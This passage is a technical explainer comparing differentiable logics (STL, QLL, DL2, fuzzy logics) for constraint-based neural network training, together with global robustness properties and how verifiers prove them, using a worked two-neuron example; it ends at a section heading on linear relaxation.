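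Signal temporal logic (STL) comes from control engineering, where it describes how a system should behave over time, for instance that a robot must always stay clear of a wall and eventually reach a door. Engineers score a behaviour with a number that is positive when the behaviour meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't. They call this score a robustness metric, which is unrelated to adversarial examples. The traditional metric uses the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and a change of sign for "not". It uses the minimum over time for "always" and the maximum over time for "eventually".

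The minimum is a poor teacher, because it depends on the worst part alone. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem: if several parts of a requirement are equally bad, improving one of them leaves the minimum where it was. They replaced it with a smoother formula. For parts a₁ to a_M with minimum a_min, let dᵢ = (aᵢ − a_min)/a_min. Then

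- if a_min > 0, the value is Σ aᵢ·e^(−ν·dᵢ) / Σ e^(−ν·dᵢ);
- if a_min < 0, the value is a_min · Σ e^((1+ν)·dᵢ) / Σ e^(ν·dᵢ);
- if a_min = 0, the value is 0.

The first line is an average that gives the smallest part the most weight, and the constant ν controls how strongly. To compute "or", one flips all signs, applies "and" and flips the result back. Researchers who now call STL a differentiable logic usually mean these formulas. The third line can cause trouble, for example when an engineer requires the correct class to score at least as high as every class and forgets to exclude that class itself. One comparison is then always exactly zero, so the conjunction can never rise above zero, and it stays flat at zero once all the other comparisons hold.

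Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues introduced in 2026, also uses the whole number line, but lower values count as truer because training minimises the loss. A comparison a ≤ b has the value a − b, with no cut-off at zero. At x = 0 in the two-neuron network, the constraint "m is at least zero" has the value −1 and the slope −0.5, so even a search that maximises the constraint's own loss has a slope to follow. For "and" and "or", QLL uses the log-sum-exp function, a smooth approximation to the maximum. In these experiments, networks trained with QLL passed formal verification at least as often as those trained with any rival.

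| Logic | True when | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 | a + b | a·b |
| Gödel (fuzzy) | 1 | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Łukasiewicz (fuzzy) | 1 | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) |
| Product (fuzzy) | 1 | a·b | a + b − a·b |
| Yager (fuzzy) | 1 | max(1 − ((1−a)^r + (1−b)^r)^(1/r), 0) | min((a^r + b^r)^(1/r), 1) |
| Traditional STL | 0 or more | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| QLL | 0 or less | (1/p)·log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) | −(1/p)·log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)) |

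The constants r and p are adjustable. Yager's logic is the same as Łukasiewicz's at r = 1 and approaches Gödel's as r grows, while QLL approaches the exact maximum and minimum as p grows.

These rules behave very differently in the earlier case of four alternatives, each missed by 0.1. For the fuzzy logics, the table below uses an assumed truth value of 0.9 for each alternative.

| Logic | Loss | Slope in each gap |
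|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Product | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 |
| Gödel | 0.1 | depends on how ties are broken |
| STL (2020 version) | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| QLL with p = 5 | −0.177 | 0.25 |

Product logic gives the same result as DL2, because 1 minus its "or" is the product of the individual losses. In Łukasiewicz's logic, the truth values add up to 3.6, which the "or" formula caps at 1, so the loss is zero even though no alternative is fully true. Fischer and colleagues point out that the "and" formula in this logic can get stuck at zero. If two statements have truth values of 0.2 each, a + b − 1 is negative, so the formula returns zero and small changes to the values don't alter the result, which prevents training from starting.

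QLL has a good slope here, but its loss is negative, which should mean "true", even though all four alternatives fail. Combining k equal values shifts the result by log(k)/p, downwards for "or" and upwards for "and". So if the network satisfies two requirements by 0.1 each, joining them with "and" at p = 5 gives about +0.04, which counts as a failure. The theorem that QLL's sign matches the truth of the formula applies only in the limit of infinite p, where the connectives become the ordinary maximum and minimum. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous bound linking the loss to whether the constraint holds.

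STL's "and" has the correct sign but is not smooth everywhere. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that this is unavoidable for any "and" that has the correct sign and returns a whenever all its inputs are a. Suppose one input is zero and the other is positive. The result must be zero, because it changes sign when the first input does. So starting from the point where both inputs are zero, raising either one alone leaves the result at zero. If the function were smooth there, raising both by a small amount h would also leave the result at zero to first order, but the result should be h. The function therefore has a kink at this point, where the whole requirement turns from false to true.

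### The properties that no "and" can combine

Idempotence means returning a whenever all inputs are a, so writing the same requirement twice does not change its weight. Associativity means that grouping makes no difference, so "(A and B) and C" has the same value as "A and (B and C)". Shadow-lifting, which Varnai and Dimarogonas introduced to address the shadowing problem, requires that when all parts have the same non-zero value, raising any one of them raises the whole. Formally, every partial derivative at such a point must be positive.

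Varnai and Dimarogonas argued that no "and" can have all three properties. Under the first two, repeated values merge, so the lists {1, 1, 1+h} and {1, 1+h, 1+h} both reduce to {1, 1+h} and must have the same value. But shadow-lifting should make the second list score higher. Ślusarz and colleagues reported in 2023 that this argument fails within their formal framework, and they listed the impossibility result as a conjecture for future work. One gap is that the definition of shadow-lifting covers only points where all parts are equal, and the parts of these lists are not.

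A slightly different calculation closes that gap for any "and" that is differentiable at equal inputs. Write A(a, b) for its value, and let both inputs equal ρ. By idempotence, raising both by h raises the result by exactly h, so the two slopes add up to 1. Shadow-lifting makes both positive, which puts the slope s in the second input strictly between 0 and 1. Associativity and idempotence together give

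A(ρ, A(ρ, ρ + h)) = A(A(ρ, ρ), ρ + h) = A(ρ, ρ + h)

For small h, the right-hand side is about ρ + s·h. The left-hand side is about ρ + s²·h, because the inner "and" multiplies h by s and the outer one does so again. The two sides agree only if s = s², which is impossible for s strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore holds for the kind of function that gradient training needs.

Researchers have since checked much of this theory by computer, but not the impossibility theorem. In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues used Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove that the "and" of DL2, product logic and STL has the shadow-lifting property. For STL they had to add a missing case, because the original proof covered only positive values. They also found mistakes in their own earlier work, including an attempted soundness proof for Yager's logic, which is unsound. *A Foundation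 for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) extends this work and proves that STL's "and" approaches the minimum as ν grows. In the limit it becomes associative but loses shadow-lifting. Both papers cite the impossibility theorem as proved in 2020, and neither includes it in its table of machine-checked properties.

Each logic gives up something different:

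- Gödel's logic and traditional STL give up shadow-lifting.
- DL2 and product logic give up idempotence. In DL2, stating a requirement twice doubles its loss.
- The 2020 version of STL gives up associativity. If two of three parts equal 1 and the third is 1 + h, the joint value is about 1 + h/3, but combining the parts in pairs can give 1 + h/4. Software therefore has to pass all parts to the formula at once.
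- QLL gives up idempotence as well, but the error is only the constant log(2)/p for two equal parts.

The formal definition of shadow-lifting requires the whole to become truer when a part does only in the case where the parts are equal, although Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan describe it as applying whenever a part becomes truer. With ν = 1, the STL formula combines 1 and 2 into about 1.27, but 1 and 5 into about 1.07, so improving the second part from 2 to 5 makes the whole worse. QLL's slopes are positive at all finite values, which may be one reason it did better than STL in the 2026 experiments. In those experiments, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues observed that STL's gradient often points in quite a different direction from that of the exact maximum.

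They also concluded that their results support the value of shadow-lifting, but the evidence is weak. The fuzzy logics did worst, and most of them lack the property, but they also differ from STL and QLL in their range of values, and the experiments could not separate the two effects. Product logic has shadow-lifting but did about as poorly as Gödel logic, which lacks it.

### The 2023 comparison and the weight λ

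The earlier comparison by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan is useful mainly as history, since it predates QLL and leaves out STL. It tested constraints only on individual images, without searching the ball around each one. They trained on 10% of Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), 50% of CIFAR-10 and 90% of GTSRB (images of German traffic signs). They gave 10% of the training images wrong labels so that the constraints could add something to the data.

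For the first two datasets, the constraint encoded similarity between classes. A CIFAR-10 rule might be that if the network gives "car" a probability of at least 0.1, it must rate "truck" at least as likely as "dog". The main aim was to compare ways of translating "if A then B", for which fuzzy logic offers many formulas. The table shows some of them, where a and b are the truth values of A and B. "Correct" is the percentage of images the network classified correctly, and "constraint" is the percentage on which it satisfied the constraint.

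| "If A then B" | Constraint, CIFAR-10 | Constraint, Fashion-MNIST | Correct, CIFAR-10 | Correct, Fashion-MNIST | λ (CIFAR-10; Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint in training | 48.65 | 84.31 | 79.06 | 77.55 | – |
| DL2 | 52.21 | 89.15 | 78.55 | 77.88 | 0.4; 0.6 |
| Gödel: 1 if a < b, otherwise b | 81.56 | 91.30 | 77.65 | 63.46 | 1.2; 3.0 |
| Łukasiewicz: min(1 − a + b, 1) | 87.75 | 97.28 | 76.06 | 64.64 | 6.0; 4.0 |
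| Kleene–Dienes: max(1 − a, b) | 72.94 | 80.59 | 78.82 | 75.39 | 0.6; 0.8 |
| Reichenbach: 1 − a + ab | 80.51 | 92.56 | 79.14 | 76.79 | 0.8; 0.8 |
| Reichenbach with squared inputs | 90.74 | 95.94 | 78.31 | 76.88 | 1.6; 1.0 |

The squared version of Reichenbach's formula gave the best balance between constraint satisfaction and accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it raised satisfaction by 42 percentage points and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On Fashion-MNIST, the Kleene–Dienes formula produced lower satisfaction than training without any constraint, and DL2 slightly raised accuracy. These results are exceptions to Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan's summary that every logic greatly improved satisfaction and slightly reduced accuracy.

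DL2's small gain on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the weakness in how it translates "or". DL2 treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B", so the loss is again a product. If the network gives "car" a probability of 0.3 and rates "dog" above "truck" by 0.1, the loss is 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.02. Its slope is 0.2 with respect to the gap between "dog" and "truck", and 0.1 with respect to the probability of "car". Training therefore also lowers the probability of "car", which satisfies the rule by making it no longer apply. The experiment cannot show whether this caused the poor result, and Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan think a badly chosen λ is the more likely explanation.

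The traffic-sign experiment compared versions of "and", using a constraint like the one about people: for each group of similar signs, the combined probability had to be very low or very high. A network trained without the constraint satisfied it on 49.97% of images. Training with the constraint raised this to 74.20% with Gödel's minimum, 77.25% with DL2 and 78.43% with Łukasiewicz's logic. Łukasiewicz's logic had the highest figure even though it lacks shadow-lifting, but it also had the lowest accuracy, 85.26% compared with 88.16% for DL2.

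All these rankings are uncertain because they depend on λ, the weight that multiplies the logical loss before it is added to the prediction loss. The right value depends on the logic, since a fuzzy loss never exceeds 1 while DL2's has no upper limit. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan tried 15 values between 0 and 10 for every combination of dataset, constraint and logic, each with a full training run, and kept the value with the best combined result. The chosen values ranged from 0.4 to 10. Results did not rise or fall steadily with λ, and shorter runs did not reliably predict the results of longer ones. With a poor choice of λ, a formula that should do well in theory could end up behind Gödel's, which should do badly. Flinkow and colleagues considered this search too computationally demanding for practical use.

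Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues avoided the search in 2026 by setting λ automatically from the lengths of the two gradients:

λ = 0.5 · ‖∇_w L_pred‖ / ‖∇_w L_φ‖

The gradient of the logical loss is then half as large as that of the prediction loss, whichever logic produced it. This compensates for a small slope, such as 0.001 in a DL2 "or" with four alternatives, but it can't correct a slope of exactly zero, which DL2 gives whenever the search has failed to find a violation.

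## How do constraints on training examples differ from constraints on all nearby inputs?

In a training-set constraint, every variable stands for an example from the training set. A global constraint has at least one further variable, bound by ∀, that ranges over inputs outside the set. Fischer and colleagues designed DL2, a differentiable logic, for both kinds. It turns a formula into a loss once the formula's variables have values. For a training-set constraint such as "a car looks more like a truck than like a dog", the values can come straight from the training set. Robustness is a global constraint that also covers inputs nobody has collected, so training has to search for them.

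### DL2's paired constraints

Fischer and colleagues wrote three properties in both forms. In the table, x and x′ are random training images, y is the label of x, f gives the scores, and p gives the probabilities. B(x) is the cube of radius 0.3 around x, restricted to valid pixel values. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are equal.

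| Property | Training-set constraint | Global constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | ‖x − x′‖₂ < ε₁ ⇒ KL(p(x), p(x′)) < ε₂ | ∀z ∈ B(x): log p(z)_y > δ |
| Lipschitz | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ < L·‖x − x′‖₂ | ∀z ∈ B(x), ∀z′ ∈ B(x′): ‖f(z) − f(z′)‖₂ < L·‖z − z′‖₂ |
| Class similarity | y = car ⇒ f(x)_truck > f(x)_dog + δ | ∀z ∈ B(x): y = car ⇒ f(z)_truck > f(z)_dog + δ |

The full class-similarity constraint has five such rules, for cars, deer, planes, dogs and cats.

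A training-set constraint is a finite conjunction with one term per sampled image or pair, so the program can run the network on those images and compute the loss directly, without a search. A global constraint needs a projected gradient descent (PGD) search around every image before each weight update, and the Lipschitz version moves two points at once. The searches took 50 steps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and between 5 and 10 on CIFAR-10, and each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network.

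### The 2019 results

Fischer and colleagues trained each network for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), once with the ordinary classification loss and once with DL2's loss added. They used small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet-18, a larger standard network, for CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of cases that satisfied each constraint after ordinary training and then after training with DL2.

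| Constraint | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, training-set | 97.90 → 99.41 | 94.50 → 98.36 | 91.39 → 95.46 |
| Robustness, global | 0.00 → 99.96 | 0.00 → 99.91 | 0.00 → 99.95 |
| Lipschitz, training-set | 9.65 → 99.90 | 5.62 → 99.78 | 5.00 → 99.41 |
| Lipschitz, global | 0.00 → 100.00 | 0.00 → 98.64 | 0.00 → 99.55 |
| Class similarity, training-set | – | – | 93.67 → 99.68 |
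| Class similarity, global | – | – | 50.47 → 99.42 |

Classification accuracy fell by at most 4.2 percentage points in all but one of these runs. The exception was the global Lipschitz constraint on Fashion-MNIST, which lowered accuracy from 92.79% to 81.10%.

Fischer and colleagues estimate that each epoch takes roughly 2 times as long with training-set constraints and 10 times as long with global ones. Their detailed timings for the constraints above vary more, from 1.6 to 2.5 times as long for training-set constraints and from 5.6 to 61 times for global ones. Much of this variation comes from the number of search steps. Training with global robustness took 61 times as long on MNIST, with 50 steps, and 10 times as long on CIFAR-10, with 7 steps.

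The two robustness constraints differ in content as well as scope, so scope alone may not explain why ordinary training nearly always satisfied the constraint on the data and never satisfied it nearby. The training-set version ignores labels and only compares the network's outputs for two images. Any pair further apart than ε₁ satisfies it automatically, so some of the 91% to 98% may be such pairs. It is also lenient even for close pairs. On MNIST, ε₂ is 2.9, so if the network gives one image a 100% probability of being a 4, it needs to give a close neighbour a probability of only about 5.5%, whereas the global version requires a high probability for the correct class.

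Class similarity is a better comparison because both forms state the same rules, though the global form demands a larger gap (δ = 1 instead of 0.01). Ordinary training satisfied the global form for 50.47% of images, but half of all images satisfy it whatever the network does, because the rules cover only five of CIFAR-10's ten equally large classes. Among images to which a rule applied, ordinary training therefore seems to have satisfied the global form for only about 1%, compared with about 87% for the training-set form.

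Only the Lipschitz constraint on CIFAR-10 uses the same constant, L = 1, for both the training examples and all nearby inputs. Ordinary training satisfied the training-set form in only 5% of cases, so a constraint can be hard to satisfy even when it applies only to the training data. Flinkow and colleagues noted in 2023 that this was the only training-set constraint whose satisfaction DL2 improved substantially.

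The high global satisfaction figures come from testing with attacks, and no verifier checked the networks. The robustness figures are especially doubtful. A log-probability is never above zero, so the listed threshold δ = 0.52 makes sense only as a probability. The constraint must then fail for every image that the network misclassifies, because the cube B(x) contains x itself. On CIFAR-10 the network misclassified 7.8% of images, yet the reported satisfaction is 99.95%. Either the search missed violations at x, or the experiment tested a weaker constraint than the published one. The radius of 0.3 is another reason for doubt, because even at 8/255, about a tenth of that radius, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench in 2026 failed on about a quarter of the images.

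### What lies between the examples

The loss for a constraint on training examples depends only on the network's outputs for those examples. Two networks that give the same outputs for them have the same loss, however much they differ on other inputs.

The two-neuron network from the first section can satisfy a constraint on every pair of training examples and still violate it at inputs between them. If the training examples are −1, 0 and 0.7, their margins are 0.5, 1 and 0.05. The steepest slope between any two examples is about 1.36 in magnitude, from the change of 0.95 between 0 and 0.7, so the training-set Lipschitz constraint with L = 1.5 holds for every pair. But between 0.5 and 0.7 the margin has slope −6, four times the limit in magnitude, and it becomes negative just beyond 0.7.

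Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023) point out in *DeepSaDe* that removing every violation from the training set guarantees nothing about other inputs. Success on unseen test images still indicates how often the constraint holds for inputs drawn in the same way, but not for inputs that an attacker has searched for or inputs from a source that has changed since the test.

### "For all" over a minibatch

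Many systems that train networks with logic make this substitution wherever a formula says "for all". *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) defines the quantifier over a finite set of objects and computes it by combining the formula's truth values for those objects. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) describes a widely used framework that also evaluates formulas on concrete data. In its implementation, *LTNtorch* (2024), a variable stands for a finite sequence of individuals, usually a minibatch, the small group of examples used for one weight update.

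How the truth values are combined matters too. Fuzzy logics can apply their "and" repeatedly. Logic Tensor Networks can use a kind of average, given in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026):

∀ = 1 − ( (1/n) · Σ (1 − uᵢ)^p )^(1/p)

where u₁ to u_n are the truth values and a larger p makes the quantifier stricter. The table applies four versions to a batch of 128 examples.

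| "For all" computed as | All 128 have truth 0.99 | 127 have truth 1, one has truth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.99 | 0 |
| Product | 0.28 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz "and" | 0 | 0 |
| Average with p = 2 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The minimum has the right value in both cases, but its gradient reaches only one example at a time. Łukasiewicz's "and" again stays at zero. The average has a gradient for every example that falls short, but it gives a false "for all" a truth value of 91%. With the same single counterexample in a batch of 12,800, that value would be 99%.

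Batch size can also change how much a rule affects training. *logLTN* (2023) uses logarithms of truth values, which turn their product into a sum. A "for all" rule over m examples then has m times the total gradient of a "there exists" rule, so the "there exists" rule has relatively little influence in large batches. *logLTN* replaces the sum with a mean to remove this effect.

None of these choices restores the original meaning of "for all". The formula can be fully true on one batch, false on the next, and false at countless inputs that are in neither. Flinkow and colleagues describe this as a loss of soundness. Van Krieken and colleagues use rules such as "the parts of a chair are cushions or armrests" to correct a network's labels for objects in unlabelled pictures. The loss matters little for that purpose, because only the objects in those pictures count. It matters much more for a safety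 requirement, which must also hold at inputs that are in no batch.

A PGD search also tests only finitely many points, but it looks for points where the network does badly, whereas a minibatch contains examples drawn from the data regardless of how the network performs on them.

### Three meanings of "global"

Researchers use "global" for at least three different requirements:

| Where the property must hold | Form |
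|---|---|
| Near every training example | for each example x̂, ∀z: ‖z − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ Q(f(z)) |
| Throughout a fixed region | ∀x: l ≤ x ≤ u ⇒ Q(f(x)) |
| For every pair of nearby inputs | ∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) and f(x′) agree |

DL2's global constraints are the kind in the top row. Most of the verification literature calls this property local robustness, because it covers only inputs near known examples. Chen, Liao and colleagues point out in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) that DL2's training achieves only local robustness, because it relies on adversarial training.

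In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues described properties that apply to a fixed hyper-rectangle, or box, of inputs, such as a range of sensor readings in which an aircraft must not receive a certain instruction. These domain-wide properties don't refer to any training example. Goyal and colleagues guarantee such properties during training. They set the bounds of the box to the smallest and largest values of each input in the training data. A constraint solver then chooses the last layer's weights so that the property holds throughout the box, while gradient descent trains the earlier layers. Each gradient step can break the guarantee, so the program saves the network before each step.

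The requirement in the bottom row compares two runs of the same network, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls this a relational property. The requirement is stronger than local robustness because it also covers inputs unlike any in the training set. Chen and colleagues want this for security software because attackers change their behaviour and new malware often looks unlike the old.

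### Why all pairs cannot agree

Only a constant classifier can assign the same class to every pair of inputs within ε of each other. Take any two images a and b, and turn a into b along a straight line in equal steps no longer than ε. Each image on the way has the same class as the one before it, so a and b have the same class. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, no two images are more than 1 apart under the maximum norm. Ten steps are then enough to turn any photograph of a cat into any photograph of a dog when ε = 0.1, and 32 are enough when ε = 8/255.

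The same argument works on any connected domain, even if a straight line between two points would leave it. Let R be the set of all points that can be reached from a by a chain of steps of at most ε. Any point within ε of a point in R is also in R, so every point outside R is more than ε away from every point in R. A connected domain cannot be split into two parts with such a gap between them, so R is the whole domain and every point has the same class as a.

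The two-neuron network violates the property for every ε, however small, because its answer changes at x ≈ 0.708. With ε = 0.01, the points 0.70 and 0.71 are a counterexample.

Limits on how far the scores may move avoid this problem because small changes can add up along the chain. If no score may move by more than δ in a step of 0.1, it can still move by up to 10δ over the ten steps between a cat and a dog. Requirements on the class need a gap between the classes, and researchers have proposed two ways to create one.

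### Abstaining near the boundary

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an output, ⊥, that lets the classifier abstain. Two inputs within ε of each other must get the same class unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. A chain of inputs that starts at one classified as a cat and ends at one classified as a dog, with each step no longer than ε, must therefore include an input on which the classifier abstains.

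The construction uses a bound K_i on how fast the score of each class i can change anywhere in the input space. The classifier returns class j only if j's score exceeds the score of every other class i by more than (K_i + K_j)·r. As with the guaranteed radius in the first section, a lead this large keeps the original network's prediction constant within distance r. Setting r = ε/2 ensures that if the classifier returns a class for each of two inputs within ε of each other, the classes are the same. This is because the midpoint of the two inputs lies within ε/2 of both, so the original network must give it the same class as each input.

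For the two-neuron network, the bound can be applied directly to the margin, as Leino and colleagues do in a tighter version. The steepest slope is 6, so with ε = 0.1 the classifier abstains wherever the margin lies between −0.3 and 0.3, which is the strip of inputs from 0.658 to 0.758, 0.1 wide. With ε = 0.2 the margin limit doubles to 0.6, and the classifier also abstains on every input below −0.8, although the decision boundary is more than 1.5 away. A single bound for the whole input space takes little compute, but it applies the steepest slope even to flat regions.

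Training can reduce this waste. Leino and colleagues treat abstention (⊥) as a class that is never correct, so abstaining on a training example raises the loss, which discourages unnecessary steepness. They also proved that if bounds computed separately for each input can certify some finite set of points, another network exists that certifies the same points with a single bound for all inputs, though the proof does not show that training will find it. In 2021 their method gave correct, guaranteed answers for 63% of MNIST digits at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, the best result at the time. A classifier that always abstains would also satisfy the definition, so the guarantee is of little use unless accuracy is reported too.

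The guarantee also depends on computing K correctly. Leino and colleagues used the power method, which approaches the required value from below, so stopping early gives a bound that is too small. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that earlier certification programs were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved the program correct.

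### Confidence thresholds

Another way to create the gap is to require agreement only where the network is confident. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, compare two versions. Confidence here means the highest softmax probability, and τ is the threshold:

- Asymmetric: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and the confidence at x exceeds τ, then x and x′ have the same class.
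- Symmetric: the same, but only if the confidence at x′ exceeds τ as well.

Suppose a small change to an input shifts a classifier's prediction from "dog" with 95% confidence to "cat" with 60% confidence. With τ = 80%, this violates the asymmetric version but not the symmetric one. Athavale and colleagues, who introduced the symmetric version, argue that it suits systems that send doubtful cases to a person. This version is the same as Leino and colleagues' definition applied to a classifier that abstains when its confidence is τ or less.

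In the two-neuron network with τ = 60%, one confident region ends at 0.641 and the other begins at 0.776. The symmetric property therefore holds for any ε below 0.135, the gap between the regions. The asymmetric property holds only for ε below about 0.068, the distance from a confident region to the decision boundary.

Both properties depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the margin by 1,000 changes none of the network's answers but shrinks the gap between the confident regions to about 0.0001. After dividing the margin by 1,000, an input reaches 60% confidence only if its original margin was at least in the hundreds. The property then holds because it never applies to the inputs of interest. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) reports a case of this. It searched for the lowest threshold at which networks built from logic gates satisfied a global robustness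 property, and for the larger permitted changes on one dataset, no input could reach that threshold.

Proving either property takes a lot of computation because the verifier has to follow two inputs through the network at once. An earlier method handled networks with up to 15 ReLU neurons. Athavale and colleagues' program, TwoSafe, also bounds the difference between the two runs, and it handled networks with 500. The table shows some of its results with a two-hour time limit.

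| Network | ReLUs | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classification | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | timed out | proved in 58 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | timed out | proved in 6,914 s |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved in 1.4 s | proved in 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | timed out | proved in 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample in 11 s |

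These proofs cover every pair in a large box of inputs, but the two inputs in each pair are very close together. The inputs for activity recognition run from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.001 is one two-thousandth of the range. At that radius and τ = 60%, TwoSafe proved both properties for the largest of these three networks within seconds, but it timed out or needed almost two hours on the other two. The largest network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which may explain the difference.

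### Verified security classifiers

Chen and colleagues built the requirement into training and chose properties that reflect what an attacker can afford to change. One property applies to a classifier that detects web pages that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. If the classifier is at least 98% confident that a page is malicious, changing features that cost the attacker almost nothing to alter must not make the page appear harmless. Another property, monotonicity, requires that the classifier's maliciousness score never fall when a suspicious feature increases. Both properties apply to all pairs of inputs that differ in the stated way.

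Their classifiers are sums of if-then rules, similar to decision trees, which makes exact verification easier than for neural networks. Training adds rules to improve accuracy, and a verifier then looks for a pair of inputs that violates a property. Each pair it finds becomes a permanent constraint on the weights, and training continues until the verifier proves that no violations remain. The procedure can fail to find a classifier that satisfies the properties, but any classifier it returns does satisfy them.

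A classifier for Twitter spam accounts with five proved properties caught 81.6% of spammers, while an ordinary one caught 87.0%. Its false alarm rate was 2.4%, up from 2.3%. For the mining pages, a classifier with four proved properties still detected 100%, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. Median training time with the properties ranged from 25 minutes on the smallest dataset to three days on the largest, while ordinary training took a minute.

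Chen and colleagues also used DL2 to train neural networks to satisfy the same properties, but only near training examples. They then used PGD to search for violations of the full properties. Of the 15 networks, 13 violated the full version of a property they had been trained for. The attack found no counterexample for the other two, so it is unknown whether they satisfy the full properties.

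## How does a verifier prove that no violation exists?

An attack that finds nothing leaves the question open, as it did for two of the networks that Chen and colleagues trained with DL2. A verifier also looks for a counterexample, but if it finds none, its search amounts to a proof. To check "for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", it asks whether the opposite has a solution:

∃x: P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x))

Any solution is a counterexample, and showing that no solution exists proves the property. Verifiers report SAT (satisfiable) when they find a counterexample and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) when they prove the property.

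The two-neuron network from the first section has the margin

m(x) = 0.5 + 0.5·ReLU(x + 1) − 6.5·ReLU(x − 0.5)

With ε = 0.7, the verifier must determine whether any x between −0.7 and 0.7 gives m(x) ≤ 0. The earlier argument about slopes showed that no such x exists, but it relied on seeing the whole graph. Nobody can draw the graph of a network with 784 inputs, so verifiers work from the formula.

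### Exact encodings

A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive, and then passes the input on. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. If a verifier assumes a state for every neuron, the network becomes linear and the query becomes a list of linear inequalities, which linear programming solves efficiently. Two neurons give four combinations:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Margin | Why there is no violation for ε = 0.7 |
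|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 1 + 0.5x | it would need x ≤ −2 |
| active | active | 4.25 − 6x | it would need x ≥ 17/24 ≈ 0.708 |
| inactive | inactive | 0.5 | the margin is always positive |
| inactive | active | 3.75 − 6.5x | the states need both x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 0.5 |

With ε = 1, every x from 17/24 to 1 is a solution in the second row, and therefore a counterexample.

The number of combinations doubles with each neuron. A network with 300 neurons, a common size for aircraft collision avoidance, has 2^300 combinations, about 2·10^90. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical case analysis with arithmetic, can skip most of these. Reluplex, an influential verifier from 2017, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and considers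 a neuron's two states separately only if the repairs keep failing. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe two later approaches. Marabou 2.0 adds up all the inconsistencies and searches for a point where the total is zero. NeuralSAT records combinations of states that have proved impossible, such as "first inactive, second active" above, and skips every later case that contains one.

Mixed-integer programming is another exact method. It gives each neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1. The second neuron's input z = x − 0.5 lies between −1.2 and 0.2 when ε = 0.7, and four inequalities describe its output y:

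y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 0.2·a, y ≤ z + 1.2·(1 − a)

If a = 0, y must be 0, and if a = 1, y must equal z. A solver can then minimise the margin under these constraints, which gives a minimum of 0.05.

Such solvers usually begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, because the problem is then an ordinary linear program. The third inequality says that a is at least 5y. Putting this into the fourth gives y ≤ z + 1.2 − 6y, or

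y ≤ (z + 1.2)/7 = (x + 0.7)/7

This straight line is also the basis of the fastest verifiers, which often need no integer variables at all.

### Interval bounds

The limits −1.2 and 0.2 came from interval arithmetic, the cheapest way to bound a network. It passes a lower and an upper limit through each layer. For a layer that computes Wx + b from inputs between l and u, the limits are

lower = W⁺·l + W⁻·u + b

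upper = W⁺·u + W⁻·l + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

For ε = 0.7, the first neuron's output lies between 0.3 and 1.7 and the second's between 0 and 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 + 0.5·0.3 − 6.5·0.2 = −0.65. This bound does not settle whether a violation exists, since the true minimum could be anywhere above −0.65. The calculation combines the first neuron's output at x = −0.7 with the second's at x = 0.7, but no single input produces both.

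These errors multiply with depth. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the tighter bounds described below with interval bounds. This moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 in one with six such layers.

Verifiers still compute intervals first, because intervals show which neurons cannot change state within the ball. The first neuron's input is never below 0.3, so the neuron is always active and computes x + 1. Researchers call such neurons stable. The second neuron is unstable because its input can be positive or negative.

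### Linear relaxation of ReLU

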